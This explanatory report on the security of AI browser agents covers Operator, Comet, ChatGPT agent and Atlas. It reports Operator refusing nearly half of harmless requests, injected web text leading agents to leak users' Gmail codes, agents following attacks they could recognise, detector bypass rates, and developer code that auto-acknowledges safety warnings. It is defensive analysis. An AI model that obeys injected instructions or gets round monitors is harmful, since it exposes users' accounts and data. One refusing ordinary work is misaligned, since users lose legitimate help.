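OpenAI deliberately made Operator especially quick to refuse requests in its first release. On OpenAI's standard test for ChatGPT, Operator responded properly to only 55% of the harmless requests meant to detect excessive refusal, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, its underlying model.

These were conversational prompts, and such tests usually contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate of nearly half may not apply to ordinary tasks such as grocery orders. In May, OpenAI published a score for browser tasks that put the original Operator's rate of excessive refusals at 30%.

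Operator's caution brought some benefit. On a harder set of harmful requests, 92% of its responses were safe, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. But for sexually exploitative content, Operator scored lower than GPT-4o, at 70% to 77%.

Some of the lost usefulness came from policy. In the system prompt, OpenAI instructed Operator to refuse tasks related to alcohol, cigarettes, weapons, gambling and song lyrics. Willison guessed that OpenAI included lyrics to avoid a fight with the music industry. A customer could have Operator order groceries from Instacart, one of OpenAI's launch partners, but not wine.

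OpenAI seems to have recognized the risk that an agent would refuse ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, an unofficial copy, the instructions opened by telling the model to help with online tasks, "even purchases and tasks involving sensitive information". Erring toward refusal was defensible in a preview with few users, because they could do refused tasks by hand, but the same refusal rate in a mass-market product would drive people to less careful agents.

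### The move to o3

On May 23, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with a version of o3, its newer reasoning model. It reused the training data and methods from the first version to teach the new model to resist injections and refuse harmful tasks. It also ran most of the same tests again:

| Test | Original Operator | o3 Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
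| Follows a prompt injection | 23% | 20% |
| Refuses illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless agentic requests | 30% | 13% |

The clearest improvement is that Operator became less likely to refuse legitimate work. It did so while refusing all the harmful tasks in these tests, so some of the original model's caution was unnecessary for safety. A better model could distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones more often.

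The gains in confirmations and injection resistance are much smaller. Two percentage points on 607 tasks is about a dozen tasks, and three points on 31 scenarios is one scenario, so either gain could be chance. o3 Operator did ask for confirmation in every financial transaction in the test, where missing one would be worse than missing one when moving files.

OpenAI also reports that o3 Operator scored 0.97 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.37 for the original Operator. StrongREJECT is a public test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. But in January OpenAI reported 0.66 for the original Operator and 0.37 for plain GPT-4o. OpenAI may have used a different measure or copied the wrong model's score. The new model probably did improve, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

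OpenAI did not change the monitor, which it called the primary layer of defense against injections, so most of Operator's protection stayed the same under the new model. This makes sense as engineering, since the monitor worked from screenshots and did not depend on which model took the actions. The upgrade therefore changed the part that mattered less for this risk. If the independent estimate is taken at face value, the change from 23% to 20% lowers the joint failure rate only from 0.30% to 0.26%.

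OpenAI added one new check, a manual review of nine scenarios in which Operator might leak private data. The company found that the remaining risk was low and expected confirmations to prevent most such leaks. Nine scenarios are too few to support much confidence, especially since Rehberger had demonstrated this kind of leak. OpenAI retested Operator when it launched ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor.

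### The API version

OpenAI had released the original model to selected developers on March 11, 2025, under the name computer-use-preview. Developers could use it to control an entire desktop as well as a browser. It was less reliable on desktops, completing 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, and OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) recommends human oversight for desktop tasks.

OpenAI saw several new risks in this version. A successful injection could do more damage on a local computer than in a remote browser. Developers could change the system message, which made the model's refusals easier to bypass, and they could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misuse and supplied a starter setup that ran in a container.

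Developers also had to do much of what Operator's interface had done for its users. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, the documentation for the same model on Microsoft's cloud service, explains how the safety checks worked:

1. The developer's program sends a screenshot and, if the developer chooses, the address of the page.
2. The system checks whether the screenshot contains hostile instructions, whether the site is irrelevant to the conversation, and whether the site is sensitive.
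3. If a check raises a concern, the model's next action arrives with a warning attached.
4. The program is supposed to show the warning to the end user, who reviews what the agent is doing.
5. The program acknowledges the warning in its next request. Without the acknowledgment, the run stops with an error.

Two of the three checks needed the page's address, but sending it was optional. Developers who left it out lost both checks, including the one that warned about sensitive sites.

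Another gap is that the developer's program receives the flagged action and the warning together, and the program performs the action. OpenAI can withhold the next step but can't undo a click, so a program that clicks first and deals with the warning afterward would pass the check and still do the harm. Microsoft's sample code handles this correctly by asking a person to type "y" before it carries out the action.

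The acknowledgment does not prove that anyone read the warning. *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, which provides browsers for agents, includes starter code that acknowledges every warning automatically. Steel tells developers to require human approval instead before real use, but they can easily leave the setting unchanged. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose agent controlled Windows repeatedly got this error and asked how to make the agent ignore it and continue.

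Microsoft advises developers to make sure someone is actively watching when an agent uses sensitive sites. It leaves the method to developers and suggests collecting data on whether the user is engaged with the page. Operator's users got watch mode automatically, while users of products built on the API had it only if the developer built it.

The model's trained behavior of asking for confirmation did carry over, but OpenAI warned developers that it was "not fully reliable". The company told them to have a person approve actions with real-world consequences, and it discouraged trusting the model in fully logged-in environments or with high-stakes tasks.

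The model's habit of asking for confirmation could be awkward to handle in a program. In another forum post, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present*, a developer describes receiving a reasoning summary about confirming an action with the user. The API had attached no warning, and the model had requested only a screenshot, so the developer did not know how to reply. Programs had to handle both the model's own questions and the API's warnings, which were separate mechanisms.

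Developers could also tell the model not to ask questions. OpenAI did this in a published OSWorld demonstration, whose prompt included the words "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation". The instruction is harmless in a test environment, but in a live email account it would discourage the model from asking for confirmation, the behavior OpenAI relied on most to prevent mistakes.

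The API stayed on the GPT-4o-based model when Operator moved to o3, so developers with the most safety work to do did not get the improved model. OpenAI has since deprecated the preview tool and improved the defaults. Its newer sample program, for the parcel-pickup page, stops at a pending safety check unless the developer adds a way for a person to approve it.

The newer guide also includes a risk policy that developers can copy into their agents' instructions. The user has to take over for the final step of changing a password. The agent asks immediately before deleting data or confirming a financial transaction. It may log in to a site or upload a file without asking again if the user's original request explicitly allowed it. Operator had to leave CAPTCHAs to the user, but the newer policy lets the agent solve them if the user confirms.

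## July 2025 onwards: Perplexity Comet inside the user's own browser

Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, launched the Comet browser in July 2025. Its built-in assistant can read the current page, search the browsing history and operate websites. The assistant works in the browser where the user already reads email and pays bills, whereas Operator and the cloud version of Mariner used browsers on their makers' machines.

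### Every account at once

A user who wanted Operator's help with email first had to take control of the remote browser and log in. This was inconvenient, but it limited the agent to accounts the user had deliberately opened to it. Comet doesn't require this step because the browser already holds the cookies that keep the user signed in, and websites that receive them treat the assistant as the user. The assistant could therefore open the user's inbox even when asked only to summarize a recipe.

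Takeover mode is much less useful in this setting, because an attacker doesn't need the password if the agent is already inside the account.

Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack it. The company's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) divides the product into two zones: the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and the agent's session. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history move data between the two. An attacker who can direct those tools can move that data without breaking into either zone.

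In April 2025, the auditors found four techniques for misleading the assistant. In every attack they built on these techniques, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker when the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page.

One attack used a fake system warning that happened to contain spelling mistakes. The assistant obeyed this warning, but when the auditors corrected the spelling, it identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A developer who had tested only the corrected version would have concluded that the assistant could resist this attack.

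Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". That may well be true of the attacks in the audit, but a researcher at a rival company found a very similar weakness within weeks of the launch.

### Brave's disclosure

Artem Chaikin, who works on security at Brave, found the weakness on July 25, 2025. Brave, a browser maker, was developing its own agent, and Chaikin was comparing its design with other products. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib trace the weakness to how Comet handled requests to summarize a page. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's instructions, so the model could mistake a stranger's text for the user's instructions.

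In one demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit post that had a hostile comment under it. Comet published the user's email address and a one-time password from the user's Gmail, which together are enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after asking for the summary, and no confirmation step stopped Comet from opening the inbox or publishing what it found.

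The attack also got around the same-origin policy, a much older browser protection that prevents the code on one website from reading the user's data on another. The policy restricts websites but not users, and Comet's assistant acted with the user's privileges. A Reddit comment could therefore get the assistant to read the user's Gmail, which Reddit's own code could not do.

Perplexity reacted quickly, but its fixes were incomplete:

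| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 25 | Brave reports the weakness to Perplexity |
| July 27 | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| July 28 | Brave tests again and finds the fix incomplete |
| August 11 | Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish |
| August 13 | Brave's final test suggests that the fix works |
| August 20 | Brave publishes its findings |
| After August 20 | Brave finds that similar attacks still work and reports them again |

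There is little reason to doubt Brave's finding, even though Brave has a commercial interest in showing that a competitor's agent is unsafe. Perplexity accepted the report and changed the product in response, and auditors paid by Perplexity had stolen Gmail data in much the same way three months earlier.

The August 13 test shows that a successful retest proves little about prompt injection. A developer can often fix an ordinary software bug by finding and correcting the faulty line. Here the fault was in how a model interprets language, so a fix that stops every attack a tester has thought of may still miss a reworded one.

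### Perplexity's replies to later reports

Other researchers soon reported more weaknesses. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes one found by the company LayerX. A crafted link could carry hidden instructions to Comet and expose data from connected services such as email and calendar. Because the hostile text was in the link, a filter that checks only the content of web pages would have missed it. Perplexity replied to LayerX that it could not identify any security impact, and marked the report as not applicable.

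In October 2025, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described how hidden prompts could make Comet show the user phishing links. After the initial disclosure, Perplexity reassessed the weakness and gave it a higher classification.

Such a report describes a danger because users tend to trust a link from their own assistant more than the same link in a stranger's email. A security team could understandably underrate it at first, since the assistant has only displayed text and no data has left the browser.

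Brave later disclosed vulnerabilities in Comet and another AI browser, Fellou, according to Ben's Bites' *Researchers detail systemic vulnerabilities in AI agentic browsers*. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a summary of this work on Sahib's personal website, argues that the later findings rule out bad practice at one company as the cause and that the entire industry is at risk. United Nations University, in a review of Comet for organizations, notes that Perplexity acknowledged some vulnerabilities and reported deploying fixes, while outside experts still saw risks in the underlying architecture.

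### Four layers of defense

Perplexity later published a defense with four layers. Comet classifies outside content to detect hostile instructions, separates the user's instructions from page text, asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and notifies the user when it detects something suspicious.

The classifier is a monitor, and it has the most detailed public description of the four. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, a paper from Purdue University and Perplexity, set out how such a monitor fits into a browser agent:

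1. Developers label every tool that can return content from outside, such as web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. A tool that only calculates something usually needs no label.
2. When the agent uses a labeled tool, the system takes the raw content and discards any summary that an AI has added. An attacker may have influenced the summary or worded the attack so that the summary leaves it out.
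3. The system splits long content into chunks, and the classifier checks them all at the same time. Meanwhile, the agent's model plans its next step, so the check adds little delay.
4. If the classifier flags any chunk, the system treats the whole page as hostile.
5. The system replaces the page with a short placeholder that tells the agent what happened. The agent can then change course and inform the user.

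The placeholder leaves out the details of the attack. If it included them, the agent might follow the attacker's instructions while explaining them to the user, or help the attacker work out what to change.

Zhang and colleagues also propose sending borderline cases to a slower reasoning model, which copes better with unfamiliar attacks.

The rule in step 4 favors safety at the cost of more false alarms on long pages. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of a false alarm on a page of ten chunks would be

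1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

Splitting a page can also hide an attack whose parts are harmless on their own. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

The second layer adds the boundary that Brave found missing, but it depends on the model's behavior, because labels around a page's text help only if the model follows them. Trail of Bits had misled the assistant with text that imitated messages from the system and the user.

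Evoke Security (2025), a security company's blog, lists sending an email, changing the calendar and placing an order as examples of actions that require confirmation. Confirming these actions is a sensible way to limit damage done in the user's name, but it would do less to prevent data theft. The attacks in the audit only needed the assistant to read messages and open web pages, and an agent that asked before opening every page would be useless.

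The notifications depend on the classifier, so a user gets no warning about an attack that it misses.

### Building the BrowseSafe test

Many earlier tests of injection detectors used short, obvious attacks. Real web pages are long and full of harmless commands such as "click here to continue". They also contain hidden text for screen readers and invisible form fields that hold security codes. A detector trained on simple examples might treat all of this as suspicious.

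Zhang and colleagues therefore started from 100,000 anonymized outputs of a browser agent with millions of users. They took text from real websites, wrapped it in realistic page code and added harmless distractors that resemble attacks. They then inserted an attack into about half of the pages, either by placing it in a hidden part of the code or by having a language model rewrite a visible passage to include it. This produced 14,719 pages, and they kept 3,680 of them for testing.

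Average accuracy across more than 20 detectors fell from about 90% on pages without distractors to about 81% on pages with three. The 90% figure comes from only 44 pages, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but scores on pages without distractors probably overstate a detector's accuracy.

BrowseSafe introduces a detector of the same name, fine-tuned from an open model in the Qwen family. The detector has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, which makes it fast. It typically returned a verdict in less than a second, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds, far too long to wait after each page.

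### What the detector missed

BrowseSafe had the best F1 score in the test, 0.904. F1 combines precision, which was 0.978, with recall, the share of attacks detected, which was 0.841. The detector therefore missed about 16% of the attacks.

The paper also gives a balanced accuracy of 0.912, which is the average of the recall and the share of harmless pages that the detector leaves alone. That share must therefore be

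2 × 0.912 − 0.841 = 0.983,

so BrowseSafe flagged about 1.7% of harmless pages, a little more than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues had aimed for. They point out that a product able to handle interruptions smoothly could accept 5% or 10% and catch many more attacks.

The same calculation gives rough miss rates for particular kinds of attack, if the share of harmless pages stays fixed:

| Kind of attack | Balanced accuracy | Attacks missed (approximate) |
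|---|---|---|
| In a hidden comment in the page's code | 0.99 | Under 2% |
| In text that the page hides from view | 0.98 | 2% |
| Rewritten into a visible paragraph | 0.86 | 26% |
| Partly or wholly in another language | 0.82 | 34% |

Nearly all of the missed attacks were in visible text. This is worrying because anyone who can post a review or comment can add visible text to a reputable website, while hidden code usually requires control of the site. People who ask for a summary to avoid reading the page also won't see a strange sentence that they might otherwise have noticed.

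Zhang and colleagues also retrained the detector with some kinds of data held back, to test it on unfamiliar cases. F1 rose slightly to 0.935 on new websites. It fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and to 0.788 on attacks in parts of the page where the training data had none. The test did not cover attacks in images.

Outside testers got past BrowseSafe more often than the benchmark attacks did. Underhill (2026), in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, reports that researchers at the security company Lasso got 36% of their attacks past it within hours. They used encoded text and other standard techniques, and Lasso's head of product research expected motivated attackers to do better. The 36% is not an overall attack success rate for Comet, because Lasso tested only the classifier. An attack that gets past the classifier still has to fool the agent and, for some actions,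 the user.

Perplexity had published the model for anyone to download. Other developers can add it to their own agents, but attackers can also test their attacks on it in private. This partly defeats the purpose of the placeholder, which was designed to keep attackers from learning what to change.

### Injections from real websites

The attacks in the 2025 benchmark were synthetic. Its successor, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), uses attacks from the open web. The team, from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers University, collected pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

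The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and a search for suspicious phrases brought the total to 1.15 million. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had three leading models vote twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent. Only 58,036 pages received at least four "yes" votes out of six.

That is still about 150 pages a day, so attacks on browser agents have moved beyond researchers' demonstrations. But the classifier also raised many false alarms. At most about 11% of the distinct pages it flagged contained a confirmed attack, and that assumes it flagged every confirmed page. Operator's monitor faced the same difficulty in theory, because harmless pages vastly outnumber hostile ones. If Perplexity interrupted the user at every flag, which it may not, roughly nine in ten interruptions would be needless.

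Chen and colleagues often found fake policy updates and fake verification requests on live websites, and had to add categories for both. Trail of Bits had used similar pretexts against Comet in its 2025 audit, before the browser launched.

To keep a new detector from learning the wrong lesson, the researchers made two versions of each page, identical except for the attack. A detector can't succeed on such pairs by noticing that attacks tend to appear on certain topics or sites. They trained two small detectors on the pairs, one for text and one for screenshots, and named them BrowseSafe-Guard. The scores on the pages' HTML code imply these error rates for the text detector and two much larger models:

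| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4% |

BrowseSafe-Guard did somewhat worse on the two other text formats, missing 6% to 8% of attacks, but it still had the best F1 score on each. It costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, at least 100 times less than the leading general models. The screenshot detector partly closes the gap that the first BrowseSafe left for images, though it flagged about 6% of clean pages.

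The comparison favors BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on pages from the same collection, while the larger models had only a prompt. The collection also contains only attacks that a classifier or a phrase search flagged and that the voting models then recognized. It leaves out attacks that all of them missed, so the miss rate on the web is probably higher.

### Recognizing an attack and following it anyway

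Chen and colleagues also had 15 models carry out tasks on the hostile pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack when tested separately as a detector. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the attack on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on about 2%.

This is a good argument for having a monitor. A model busy with a task can overlook something it would recognize if asked about it directly, so even a second copy of the same model, used only to look for attacks, would have caught about three quarters of these failures.

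The researchers then had another AI system revise the attacks in a sandbox with synthetic private data. It had up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original attack and using the target agent's responses to revise it after each failure. The seven target models ran without Comet's other defenses and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The original attacks succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of the 1,024 tasks. The revised attacks succeeded 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. An agent that ignores nearly every injection on the web today could therefore still be easy to attack for someone who targets it specifically. An attacker on the open web would get less feedback than this system did, but a person who buys the product can test attacks on it using a private page as often as they like.

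Agents were harder to push into actions than into false answers. Revised attacks that needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5, while those that only had to alter the agent's answer succeeded 41% and 81% of the time. Confirmations don't protect against false answers because there is no action to approve. For example, a user who asks which of two products is better may be told the one the attacker chose.

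### Permission to log in

Perplexity has since updated Comet to let users watch the assistant's actions in real time and choose when and how it acts for them, according to *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI). Comet has to get explicit permission before it logs in to a site or completes a purchase.

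The purchase rule resembles Operator's. The login rule restores some of the choice that Operator's users had about which accounts to expose. But it applies only when logging in, so it doesn't cover accounts that are already signed in, and most people stay signed in to their email for months.

Brave's researchers had recommended going further by separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. They questioned why an assistant needs access to every signed-in site to summarize a Reddit discussion. OpenAI partly took this approach with the logged-out mode in Atlas.

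A University of Washington study presented in April 2026 supports the recommendation. The researchers demonstrated an attack in which one website stole information from another, and found the conditions for similar attacks in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. David Kohlbrenner, one of the study's senior authors, advised even fairly savvy users not to trust an agent in a browser that holds their email or bank credentials, as Comet would for most people.

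## July 2025 to August 2026: ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, in July 2025. Three months later it brought the agent to Atlas, a browser that ran on the user's own computer. With each release, the agent could access more private data. OpenAI added guardrails each time, but also left more decisions about that data to the user.

### More tools in one agent

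ChatGPT agent combined Operator with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report. Operator had worked only through its remote browser. The new agent also had a text-based browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to apps such as Gmail and Google Drive.

These tools are more dangerous together. A connector can read private email, a browser can load a stranger's instructions, and a terminal can contact another server. OpenAI warned that a prompt injection could therefore do more harm than in its earlier launches.

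Operator started with Pro subscribers in the United States, but OpenAI eventually offered ChatGPT agent on its Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans in every country it supported. Plus subscribers could send the agent 40 requests a month, and Pro subscribers could send 400.

OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access in response. At launch, the terminal could send only GET requests, which ask a server for a file, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government data. Even a GET request can leak data if downloads aren't limited. An attacker could tell the agent to load an image from an address that contains a stolen password, and the attacker's server would record the address. OpenAI did not publish which servers the images could come from, so it is unclear how completely the restriction prevented such leaks.

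OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which normally carries details from one conversation to the next. This guardrail is crude but reliable, because the agent has no access to those details and so can't leak them.

Watch mode carried over from Operator. Once the agent entered a sensitive context in the visual browser, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run. This is sensible because an agent can read a password reset code in an inbox and leak it on a different site several minutes later.

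OpenAI described all three measures as launch settings that it might revisit.

### Scores against both Operators

For five tests of trained behavior, OpenAI published scores for ChatGPT agent and both versions of Operator. Higher is better in each.

| Test | Original Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
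| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The agent followed about half as many irrelevant instructions as o3 Operator. But it was more vulnerable to attacks that required it to fetch private data, for example by opening the user's inbox, and then send the data out. These attacks succeeded 33% of the time, up from 25% for o3 Operator. The increase is concerning because the new agent could fetch data from more places.

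The agent also failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 2% for o3 Operator.

OpenAI did not explain either decline. Training a model to gather information from many tools may make it more likely to follow a page's instructions to fetch something, but OpenAI published no test of this. It also did not publish the number of cases in each test. If each test had 100 cases, the drop from 75% to 67% could easily be chance, while the drop from 98% to 89% probably would not be.

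In the text-based browser, the agent ignored 99.5% of the hostile instructions. Those attacks were synthetic, while those in the visual browser came from scenarios testers had discovered. The higher score may therefore reflect easier attacks, so it doesn't show that reading a page as text is safer.

Confirmation recall barely changed. OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, presumably cases where the agent asked for confirmation but the test didn't count it. If half the failures were false negatives, the real recall would be 95.5%.

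The agent was most reliable at asking for confirmation where skipping it would do the most harm. It asked before every financial transaction, every change to permissions (such as who can open a shared document), and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 30%.

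### Two sets of figures for Operator

In July 2025, OpenAI published Operator scores that differed from those it had reported earlier. The reported confirmation recall changed from 92% to 90.8% for the first version, and from the 94% published in May to 92.1% for the o3 version. ChatGPT agent scored 91%, which is lower than both of the earlier figures but between the two July figures. OpenAI did not explain the change, but it may have revised the tasks or the way it scored them.

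The older injection scores are even harder to compare. Both versions of Operator had faced the same 31 scenarios, and one resisted 77% of the attacks and the other 80%. In July, OpenAI split the attacks into separate tests, and a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

The refusal rates for high-stakes tasks are not directly comparable either. The 94% that OpenAI reported in January covered banking transactions and other consequential decisions, while the 92% in the July table covers only financial tasks. The July table is the better basis for judging ChatGPT agent because OpenAI presumably scored all three models the same way.

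### Whether the guardrails made up for the weaker scores

The injection scores cover the model alone. OpenAI did not publish an end-to-end test, in which an attack must get past every safeguard in the finished product. It also gave no recall or false alarm rate for ChatGPT agent's monitors, though it had published both for Operator's.

A rough calculation shows how much better the other layers would need to be. If their failures are independent of the model's, they would have to miss

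1 − 25/33 ≈ 24%

fewer data-fetching attacks than o3 Operator's layers to keep the overall risk the same. That is a modest improvement for monitors that OpenAI could update quickly, so the whole product may well have been as safe as Operator. OpenAI did not publish the numbers that would settle it.

OpenAI's help page gives an example of where the guardrails would apply. A user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. A hostile comment on a restaurant page contains instructions for the agent to get a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site.

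1. The model may ignore the comment. In the test of similar attacks, it resisted 67%.
2. If it doesn't, a monitor may detect the comment and stop the agent.
3. The agent opens Gmail. In the visual browser, this starts watch mode, and the user has to stay with the conversation.
4. The agent tries to send the code. The terminal's restrictions block most ways of doing so, but the visual browser can still open the malicious site and type the code into a form. The agent is supposed to ask before it submits the form.

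If the model and the monitor both fail, watch mode is the most useful protection left, provided that the user notices the agent straying from its task. But OpenAI describes watch mode only for the visual browser. If the agent reads the same inbox through the Gmail connector, watch mode apparently doesn't start, and the user may be doing something else when the agent sends the code out.

Scheduled tasks make this gap more important. Users could set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, often when nobody is watching. Watch mode would stop a scheduled task that opens email in the browser, which is safe but inconvenient, while a task that uses a connector could continue.

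The guardrails compensate better for the drop in financial refusals. An agent that wrongly accepts a bank transfer should still ask before it sends the money, and the bank's website should trigger watch mode, so many of the missed refusals would become requests for confirmation. That is still less safe than refusing, because OpenAI had decided that a transfer was too risky even with the user's approval. The confirmation scores also don't show whether the agent asks when it is following an attacker's instructions.

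### A remote browser that fills up with accounts

ChatGPT agent's remote browser was not logged in to any of the user's accounts at first, but its cookies persisted between sessions. A user who logged in to a shop in August and an email account in September had therefore given the agent access to both. OpenAI advised users to clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions, but doing so has no visible benefit and means logging in again next time.

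Agent mode was off by default in Enterprise workspaces, and owners could limit it to certain roles. They could also ask OpenAI to block particular websites. OpenAI's blocklist covered connectors as well as the browser, so the agent could not reach a blocked site through a connector.

OpenAI's compliance logs for organizations included the conversation with the agent but not its individual actions, which would have made an incident harder to investigate. For example, an administrator could see that an employee had asked for a restaurant, but not that the agent had opened an inbox while handling the request.

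### Atlas moves the agent into the user's browser

OpenAI launched Atlas for macOS on October 21, 2025. New users could import their bookmarks, browsing history and saved passwords from another browser. Atlas was available to Free, Go, Plus and Pro users, and in beta to Business users. Enterprise and Edu users could use the beta only if their administrator enabled it. The agent was available in preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

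The agent could now use sites where the user was already signed in, as Comet's assistant could. OpenAI gave up the isolation of a remote browser and removed some of the agent's tools in exchange.

| | ChatGPT agent | Agent in Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | On OpenAI's machines | On the user's computer |
| Accounts within reach | Those the user has logged in to there | All signed-in sites, unless in logged-out mode |
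| Running code | In a terminal with restricted network access | Not allowed in the browser |
| ChatGPT's memory | Switched off at launch | Not accessible to the agent |
| Watch mode | From a sensitive context to the end of the run | On specific sensitive sites |

The bans on running code, downloading files and installing extensions protect the user's computer. A malicious extension would be especially harmful because it could keep reading pages after the agent finished its task. On launch day, OpenAI also said that the agent could not use saved passwords or autofill, so a fake login page could not get the agent to enter the user's real password.

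These restrictions keep an attack on one account from spreading to the whole machine, but they don't protect the signed-in accounts.

Two other choices made Atlas riskier. The agent could not read ChatGPT's memories, but OpenAI later noted that the agent could use browser memories, a separate record of details from sites the user had visited, if the user had turned them on. A hostile page could try to extract those details. Atlas also left the agent's visits out of the browsing history, so users could not look there to see which sites it had visited.

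Users could hide a site from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar, and OpenAI stated that ChatGPT then could not view the page's content. This should protect a bank's website better than any trained behavior, but users had to remember to use the switch for each sensitive site. They could also write standing instructions for the agent, such as which steps needed approval, but the model could fail to follow them.

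### What logged-out mode protects

In logged-out mode, the agent couldn't access the user's existing cookies and could log in to an account only with the user's specific approval. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, so it is the strongest of Atlas's safeguards against data theft.

Logged-out mode still left several things unprotected:

- Any account that the user approved during the task was exposed in the same way as before.
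- The agent still knew whatever the user had typed into the conversation, such as a home address for a delivery.
- A hostile page could still change the agent's answer.

The mode also cannot be used for tasks that require an account, such as answering email, which are often the tasks where an attack would do the most harm. Users had to decide before each task whether the convenience of using their accounts was worth the risk.

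The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, published a post that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey recommended logged-out mode whenever a task didn't require the user's accounts. He considered logged-in mode most appropriate for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. He thought adding ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking the agent to review the user's emails and take whatever action was needed.

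The advice to keep tasks narrow is sound because it makes unrelated steps easier to recognize. Opening the inbox is clearly out of place when the user has asked only for groceries, but if the user has asked the agent to handle all their email, almost any instruction in a message could seem to be part of the task.

Trusting the site is a less reliable rule, because a reputable site can display text from anyone. Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet that began with a Reddit comment, and any stranger can email a Gmail user.

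Willison liked logged-out mode but thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. His objection is reasonable, because a user who follows Stuckey's advice has to judge how trustworthy each site is and how narrowly they have worded the request, and most people have no training in either.

### Watch mode in practice

According to Stuckey, watch mode in Atlas also warned users when a site was sensitive and required them to keep its tab active. Willison tried it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on an online bank. Watch mode did not seem to start on either, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

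One person's test of two sites can't show how often watch mode failed. GitHub may not have been on OpenAI's list of sensitive sites, and Atlas may have checked only whether the site was in the active tab, which would still have been true after Willison switched to another program. But OpenAI itself had used a bank as an example of a site where the agent would pause, and a user who is looking at another program is not supervising the agent.

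Other early users found attacks that watch mode would probably not have stopped even if it had worked. Fortune (2025) described one in which a web page's buttons contained hidden commands that copied text to the clipboard. An agent that clicked one could leave a malicious link there for the user to paste later. The agent doesn't need confirmation to click a button on an ordinary page, and the ban on downloads doesn't apply because no file is downloaded. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had also manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc.

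Stuckey acknowledged that prompt injection was an unsolved problem and that attackers would spend considerable time and money on it. OpenAI prioritized systems for detecting attacks and blocking them quickly. Willison saw an advantage in this approach because OpenAI could look for new attacks across all its users and then protect everyone at once. The first people to encounter a new attack would still be unprotected.

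### An automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company began to look for new attacks before outsiders found them. It built an attacker from a language model and trained it with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. The attacker worked in a loop:

1. It wrote a possible injection, such as an email with hidden instructions.
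2. It sent the injection to a simulator, which worked out how the browser agent would behave if it came across that text.
3. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
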